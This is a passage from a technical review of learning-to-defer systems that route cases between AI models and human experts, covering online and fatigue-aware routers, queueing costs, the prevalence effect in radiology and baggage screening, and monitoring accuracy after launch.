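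In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) drop the separate training stage. Their router learns while it works, from a stream of cases and a changing group of available experts. After each case, it observes only whether the answer it used was right and, if it consulted an expert, the cost of doing so. They measure performance by regret, the router's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight.

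Under technical assumptions, the expected regret over $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The average excess loss per case therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so cutting it tenfold may take 1,000 times as many cases. If one action is almost always clearly best, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$, and the same cut needs only 100 times as many.

They tested the method on 100,000 Reuters news stories in four categories, with three simulated experts who each knew two categories and guessed on the others. In the hardest version, experts joined and left during the run, and their specialities changed from one pair of categories to another. The router mostly consulted experts who gave the right answer, and its accuracy rose over the run.

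The experts change a great deal here, but on a schedule fixed before the router acts. Regret is therefore a misleading measure for experts who react to the router. Suppose the stable router from the example runs for 100,000 cases. The expert is right 83.3% of the time throughout, and no other threshold would have done better given that record, so the regret is zero. Deferring every case would still have been 3.9 points more accurate, because the expert's record would have been different.

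The method also has to try random actions to learn. In the version used for the general guarantee, it does so about 10% of the time around the 1,000th case, and the model may then assign a random label. In medicine, that could mean a random diagnosis, so the objection to this method is stronger than the one Palomba and colleagues raise to random deferral.

### Experts who tire with use

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* has a simulated expert who does react. A counter $\rho$ goes up by one each time the router defers a case and stays the same when the model decides. The expert improves briefly while warming up, and then accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve:

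$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(\rho-\bar\rho)}}.$$

Here $w_{\text{peak}}$ is the expert's best accuracy, $w_{\text{base}}$ is the floor, $\bar\rho$ is the number of deferrals at which the decline is halfway, and $k$ sets how steep the decline is. One example expert's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%.

The router takes the image and the counter as inputs. It learns by reinforcement learning to maximize accuracy over the whole session, within a lower and an upper limit on the number of deferrals. Reinforcement learning rewards sequences of decisions instead of single ones, which matters because each deferral tires the expert somewhat.

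Suppose a session has 100 cases in random order, 50 easy and 50 hard. The model is right on 85% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. The expert is right on 90% of the first 40 deferred cases and 60% of any more. A router that sends each case to whichever is more likely to be right defers the first 40 cases, easy or hard, because the expert is then more accurate than the model on both kinds. On average, 20 of those 40 are easy, and 79.5 of the 100 cases are decided correctly. If the router defers only the 50 hard cases, the average is 84.5.

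The researchers compared their method with four earlier ones on four image datasets. They averaged accuracy over all levels of coverage, and their method was the most accurate on every dataset, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On one dataset, they also varied how quickly the expert tired and trained every method on that pattern.

| Simulated expert | Fatigue-aware router | Best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- |
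| Stays above 80% | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The advantage grows with fatigue, but this is weak evidence for planning, which can add little in this simulation. The expert's accuracy depends only on how many cases they have already handled, not on the image. For a given number of deferrals, the expert therefore gets the same number right on average, whichever cases the router chooses. At a fixed coverage, the best policy is to defer the cases where the model is weakest, as a plain confidence cut-off would. In the 100-case example, such a cut-off would do as well as the planner.

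So the gains at equal coverage probably come from somewhere else. The earlier methods may have learned poorly because the expert's accuracy kept changing during training. A comparison with a confidence cut-off would help settle this, but the four earlier methods don't include one. Planning should matter more when the router can choose how many cases to defer, or when hard cases tire the expert more than easy ones. The researchers list differences in mental effort between cases as future work.

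They also ran the same kind of simulation with a more realistic curve, taken from a 1997 study in which film readers' rate of correct recalls on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Their router still came first, but no film reader worked with it.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where deferring one query delays others. A language model answers questions and reports its confidence, and deferred questions wait in a queue for experts who are always right. The router minimises the total cost of wrong answers, expert reviews and waiting. Its best rule is to defer when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected rise in all future costs from a longer queue. This expected rise plays the same role as $q\,a'(q)$ in the example.

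For instance, suppose the penalty is 10 for an error, 1 for a review, and 0.1 per round for each waiting query, and the experts finish a query in half of the rounds. Deferring a query adds an expected waiting penalty of 0.2 if the queue is empty and 1.2 if five queries are waiting. Including the review, the total is 1.2 or 2.2. If the model is 80% reliable on a question, letting it answer has an expected penalty of 2, so the router should defer the question if the queue is empty but not if five queries are waiting.

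Their router also has to learn how reliable the model is, and it gets the true answer only for questions it defers. If it overestimates the model's reliability at a confidence level early on, it stops deferring those questions and gets no data to correct the estimate. It therefore uses the lower end of a confidence interval as its estimate, which keeps it deferring until it has enough evidence. With $K$ confidence levels, its regret grows at most roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$, and no method could do much better in the worst case.

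| Method | What the router uses | What changes in the expert | Does the expert react to the router? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mou and colleagues | The case, and the last observed outcome | Accuracy, with time | No |
| Dang and colleagues | The case, and who is available | Accuracy and availability, on a fixed schedule | No |
| *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* | The case, and the number deferred so far | Accuracy, with the number deferred | Yes, to the number of cases |
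| Saketos and colleagues | The model's confidence, and the queue | Waiting time only | Only by taking longer |

Radiologists and laboratory professionals shift their thresholds when prevalence changes, but none of the experts in these four simulations responds to the mix of cases.

### Why a fixed expert makes learning easy

Most methods assume a fixed expert partly because learning is much harder when the expert's behavior changes. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) describes the problem as a game between two cooperating players. The machine receives some information about a case and sends the human a recommendation. The human chooses an action using the recommendation and some private information, such as a patient's family history. Both then observe the result and try to improve.

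Suppose the machine is choosing among $N$ possible rules. Its regret grows with $\sqrt{\ln N}$ if it can compare many rules at once, and with $\sqrt{N}$ if it has to try them one by one. Going from 100 rules to 10,000 multiplies the first by 1.4 and the second by 10. In the worst case, the machine provably cannot avoid the $\sqrt{N}$ growth, even if the human never changes, because it doesn't know what the human would have done with a different recommendation.

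Two restrictions together make learning efficient. One is a short list of possible recommendations. The other is a condition they call policy space independence, under which the difference in performance between any two of the machine's rules is the same whatever rule the human follows. Learning to defer meets both. The machine can only give one of $K$ answers or defer, and the human is a fixed decision-maker, so there is only one human rule to consider. Its regret over $T$ cases is then at most

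$$\sqrt{8T(K+1)\ln N}.$$

When a router can make only a few different recommendations, one outcome is evidence about many candidate routers. If the router defers a scan and the doctor gets it right, that result is informative about every candidate that would also have deferred the scan. But this inference is valid only if the doctor would have given the same answer under all of those routers.

The stable router example violates the condition. If the expert is right on 90% of routed cases, a threshold of 0.9 gives an overall accuracy of 91.0%, and a threshold of 0.833 gives 90.6%. If the expert is right on 83.3%, the 0.9 threshold gives 85.7% and the 0.833 threshold gives 86.1%. Which router is better therefore depends on the expert's behavior, which itself depends on the router.

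Researchers often build a few candidate systems from past data and then test which one works best with real people. Bordt and von Luxburg show that, without further assumptions, this is close to the best anyone can do in the worst case. For a router, this would mean testing several thresholds with real experts and comparing the accuracy of the whole system, instead of retraining on the expert's latest accuracy.

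That takes a lot of data. In the example, thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 give 87.8% and 89.0%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 12,000 cases under each threshold, by the sample-size formula for two groups.

If a designer assumes that the expert's accuracy $a(q)$ follows a straight line, two measurements are enough to find the line and, from it, the best router. The designer already has two after the first deployment, since accuracy was 90% with every case deferred and 86% with 80% deferred. Retraining uses only the second. The line might be wrong far from these points, and something else may have changed between the two measurements, so randomised comparisons are safer. The function $V(x)$ that Agarwal and colleagues estimated is a more developed version of the same idea, since it predicts people's accuracy under routers that nobody has run.

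All of this needs true answers from a source other than the expert. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study systems in which the people who take the deferred cases also supply the training labels. Suppose 80% of the experts guess on cases from group A and are always right on group B, and the other 20% do the reverse. A router that starts by picking an expert at random is right on 60% of group A and 90% of group B. They prove that retraining on the system's own decisions never narrows this gap. A response effect would also go undetected, because an expert whose answers are treated as the truth always appears to be right. They propose starting with outside knowledge of which expert suits which kind of case.

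### Agents that ask a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes a similar assumption for an agent that acts over a long period and can ask for help. The idealised agent considers many possible models of the world and plans for the worst of those it finds plausible. At any step, it can let a mentor, who may be a human, choose the action instead. The agent is guaranteed to eventually do at least about as well as the mentor would, while the chance that it asks the mentor falls towards zero.

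The guarantee models the mentor as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of events. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, because the standard the agent has to reach is the mentor's own performance. But under the guarantee the agent eventually hardly ever asks for help, and the expert in the example was least accurate when rarely asked. If a human mentor gets out of practice from being asked so rarely, a policy measured early on no longer describes them. A policy that included the loss of practice would describe them, but then the standard would fall along with the mentor's skill.

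## Changing what experts see and know: mixed-in cases, feedback and base-rate information

Training a router to account for the expert's response takes a lot of data about that response. The alternative is to reduce the response by changing which cases experts see or what they know about them. Most of the evidence comes from research on the prevalence effect, where many obvious remedies failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. People still missed rare targets when experimenters delayed their answers, showed them half of the display at a time, or used an eye tracker to point out the parts they had not looked at. Asking people to pick the item most like the target removed the effect, but it produces a false alarm on every image without a target. When another team then asked whether the chosen item really was a target,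 the effect came back.

Adding positives to the list has worked better.

### Artificial threats in airport baggage

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and tells the screener who spots it that the threat was artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. The software also measures each screener's hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

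Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. In the study, 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the images for realism. After correction for the sampling method, 34% showed a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had projected it onto a bag.

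Screeners who learn to recognise artefacts could score well without getting better at finding weapons. If they caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be 82%, not 88%. The study measured realism and did not test whether projection helps screeners find real threats. A hospital could avoid artefacts by adding real scans from past patients whose outcomes it knows.

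### Known positives in a reading list

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of adding known positives when students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays, and the students got no feedback on these. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and circled the T in red after the student answered. This raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. With the added displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

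In a version with eye tracking and two possible targets, hits rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students inspected about as many items as before when they correctly answered "absent", so they were not searching more thoroughly. But the share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, apparently because their eyes went first to items resembling the target they had seen most often.

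Becker and colleagues interpret the steady false alarm rate as a sign that students had become better at telling targets from distractors, but the students may only have lowered their threshold for reporting a target. If false alarms started at 1%, lowering the threshold enough to produce that gain in hits would have raised them only to 1.8%, an increase that a study of 32 students could miss.

The gain did not spread to other kinds of target. When students searched for a T or an O and every added display contained a T, they found no more Os than before. The known cases mixed into a radiologist's workload would therefore need to include rare types of tumour as well as common ones.

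In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), Chen and Howe ran experiments that resembled mammography. In the standard arrangement, two observers searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one observer searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add known positives with feedback, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked the observers' answers. With blurred discs that imitated tumours, the alternative probably raised hits, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The experiment had only 14 observers, most of them students. Their thresholds fell even though the researchers had told them about the added targets and their purpose, which shows that deception is unnecessary.

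Mixing known cases into the routed list adds modestly to reading time. If an expert reads 200 deferred mammograms a day and the clinic adds 20 known cancers, the expert reads a tenth more and the clinic gets 400 scored cases in 20 working days. About 4 of the 200 women on the routed list in the screening example have cancer, so the additions raise prevalence from 1.9% to 11%.

If thresholds move with prevalence as they did among Evans and colleagues' radiologists, the added cases would lower the threshold by about 0.18 standard deviations. Routing alone would have lowered it by about 0.11, and the total of 0.29 is still short of the 0.40 to 0.53 given by the best-threshold calculation. Over 3,000 deferred women, the added cases would lead the radiologist to catch about two more cancers and raise about 140 more false alarms. The rate of 80 false alarms per cancer is lower than the 162 that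 US radiologists seem to accept. The estimate extrapolates from one hospital and assumes that the known cancers mixed in affect the threshold as much as those in real cases.

Finding enough known cancers would be harder than finding time to read them. Adding twenty a day over 220 working days would take 4,400 a year, about as many as a programme would find by screening 730,000 women. A clinic would have to reuse scans, which radiologists might recognise, or use healthy scans for half of the known cases. With ten cancers and ten healthy scans a day, prevalence would rise to only 6%, but the clinic could score false alarms as well as misses.

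### Blocks of frequent targets with feedback

Known positives can also come in short bursts. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues showed people 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. They interspersed ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback after each answer in these blocks. People missed no more targets in the ordinary images than in the blocks. False alarms rose, and d′, a measure of discriminability, stayed about the same, so the blocks had lowered people's threshold for reporting a target without making them better at telling targets from non-targets.

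Chen and Howe report that a block of frequent targets also lowered the thresholds for reporting a target among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and among the newly trained airport officers whom Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2013. Sensitivity (d′) rose in both groups. The officers worked through five sets of images, and banned objects were common only in the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that their better detection carried over into the fifth.

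The next table compares the experiments. In none of them did an AI router choose the images.

| Added images | Who judged | Share of images with targets | Result on the ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten blocks of 40 per 1,000 (2007) | People trained for the experiment | 2% to 16% | Fewer misses, more false alarms, same d′ |
| 50 scattered among 250 (Becker and colleagues) | Students | 10% to 25% | Fewer misses, no clear change in false alarms |
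| About 70 scattered among every 100 (Chen and Howe, blurred discs) | Mostly students | 4% to 44% | Probably fewer misses, many more false alarms, same d′ |
| A block of frequent targets (2011) | Cytologists | Not compared here | Lower threshold, higher d′ |
| A block of frequent targets (2013) | New airport officers | Not compared here | Lower threshold, higher d′ |

The 2007 schedule added 40% to the reading, compared with 10% for the 20 known cancers. Chen and Howe say the effect fades within a few dozen images, so fewer blocks might not be enough. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a less demanding version, in which a single warm-up before the session protected people for a time. Its author did not know whether a warm-up would help radiologists. Becker and colleagues found similar gains from one block and from scattered cases. Scattered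 cases also let a clinic track an expert's performance through the day.

Feedback has to be confined to the added cases. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who get feedback only during the blocks of added cases use those blocks to judge how common targets are, and so expect more targets than the ordinary images contain. Feedback on every case shows them how rare targets are and makes the prevalence effect worse. For this reason, *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity documents, advises against feedback as a remedy. It adds that security staff couldn't get feedback on every decision because nobody knows the true answers.

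Experimenters have also given people false or exaggerated feedback about their misses. In a simulated mammography task that Caruso and colleagues cite, the feedback lowered people's thresholds so much that it reversed the usual prevalence effect. A hospital could hardly mislead its radiologists this way.

### Telling experts the base rate

Telling experts how common positives are on their list gives them no extra cases to read. People use this information. Observers in Trueblood and colleagues' blood-cell experiment raised their threshold for calling a cell a blast after hearing that blasts would be rare, and Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers gained most from knowing a group's share of true statements when that share was far from the overall share.

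The closest test of professionals working with a router is the MASAI trial, which showed radiologists each exam's risk score but also changed other things.

Showing experts the base rate on a screen may influence them less than experience does. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says that people's expectation of a target builds up slowly as they do the task. Experts who start reviewing AI-routed cases would then keep some of their old expectation for a while, even if the screen shows the new rate.

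Pesenti and colleagues propose warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, and building routers that model the human response, but they tested neither idea. Their galaxy data suggest that telling people the exact mix of cases could raise accuracy. Participants whose images were 90% smooth had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.4 and classified about 65% of the images correctly. With the same d′ and the best threshold for that mix, they would have classified 91% correctly. But they would have been right on only 19% of the non-smooth galaxies, down from 86% in the study. Maximising overall accuracy means getting more of the rare class wrong, so people also need to know how much worse one error is than the other.

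Even an accurate prevalence figure can lead radiologists to count evidence twice, because the router may have selected cases using features that they also see. Giving them the cancer rate at each level of their own suspicion would avoid this, but someone would have to recalculate those rates after every change to the router.

### Holding the list to a chosen balance

A designer can also change the router instead of informing the expert. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability that case $x$ is positive, and $\pi^*$ the share of positives that the designer wants on the list. If the probabilities are accurate, the average of $p$ over the deferred cases equals the share of positives among them. With $a_0(x)$ and $b(x)$ again the expert's and the model's chances of being right, the router defers the cases with the highest score

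$$a_0(x)-b(x)-\lambda\,\big(p(x)-\pi^*\big),$$

and the designer adjusts $\lambda$ until the average of $p$ on the list equals $\pi^*$. Suppose the expert has a 10-point advantage on each of two cases, which the model rates 70% and 30% likely to be positive. With a target of 50% and $\lambda=0.2$, their scores are 0.06 and 0.14, so the router defers the less likely positive first.

Some cases that the constraint adds to the list benefit less from an expert than the ones they replace. In the screening example, a router could bring the list's prevalence back to the ordinary 0.6% by recalling the highest-scoring women itself, but it would then recall 497 healthy women whom no radiologist had assessed. Adding healthy women to the list would be no better, because a list with 57 cancers would need about 9,500 women to reach 0.6%, which is nearly the whole programme.

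Some routers need less correction because the mix of cases they defer shifts less. Pesenti and colleagues made one class of galaxy progressively rarer in the training data. That class's share of the deferred images rose from 51% to 90% with the jointly trained router and from 53% to 91% with selective prediction, but only from 46% to 67% with the router that compares the model's confidence to an estimate of the expert's. These figures don't measure how well people judged the deferred images.

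An even split is not always the best mix of cases. The galaxy participants did best on an evenly split list, probably because they expected one. Radiologists expect very few cancers, and those in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study recalled a third of the healthy women when half the women on the list had cancer.

### Monitoring after launch

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues doubt that a programme can estimate in advance how radiologists will respond to AI. They recommend tracking results after launch, for the whole group and for each radiologist.

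Recall-rate targets set before a router is introduced can mislead once it is running. In the screening example, a radiologist with a d′ of 2.2 recalls about 14% of women on the ordinary list. On the routed list, the best threshold recalls about 30%, if the model's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. That is 9% of all the women screened, because the model has cleared those it didn't route. A manager who kept the 14% target for the routed list would push radiologists back towards their old threshold and cause them to miss more cancers. Counting recalls and cancers per 1,000 women screened avoids this problem.

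Recalls show up within weeks, but missed cancers can take two years to appear. In 20 working days, a radiologist who reads 200 deferred exams a day sees about 76 cancers and, at 86% sensitivity, misses about 11. The 400 known cases mixed in over those 20 days would give an earlier warning of a fall in accuracy. If accuracy on them is around 80%, the margin of error is about 4 points. Detecting a 5-point fall reliably takes about 900 known cases before the fall and 900 after it, or 45 working days for each set.

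This margin matters if a hospital copies the airports' minimum scores. Suppose the minimum is 80% and an expert's true rate is 82%. With 400 known cases a month, chance alone would put that expert below the minimum about one month in seven. Pooling several months would make the score fairer, but a decline would take longer to detect.
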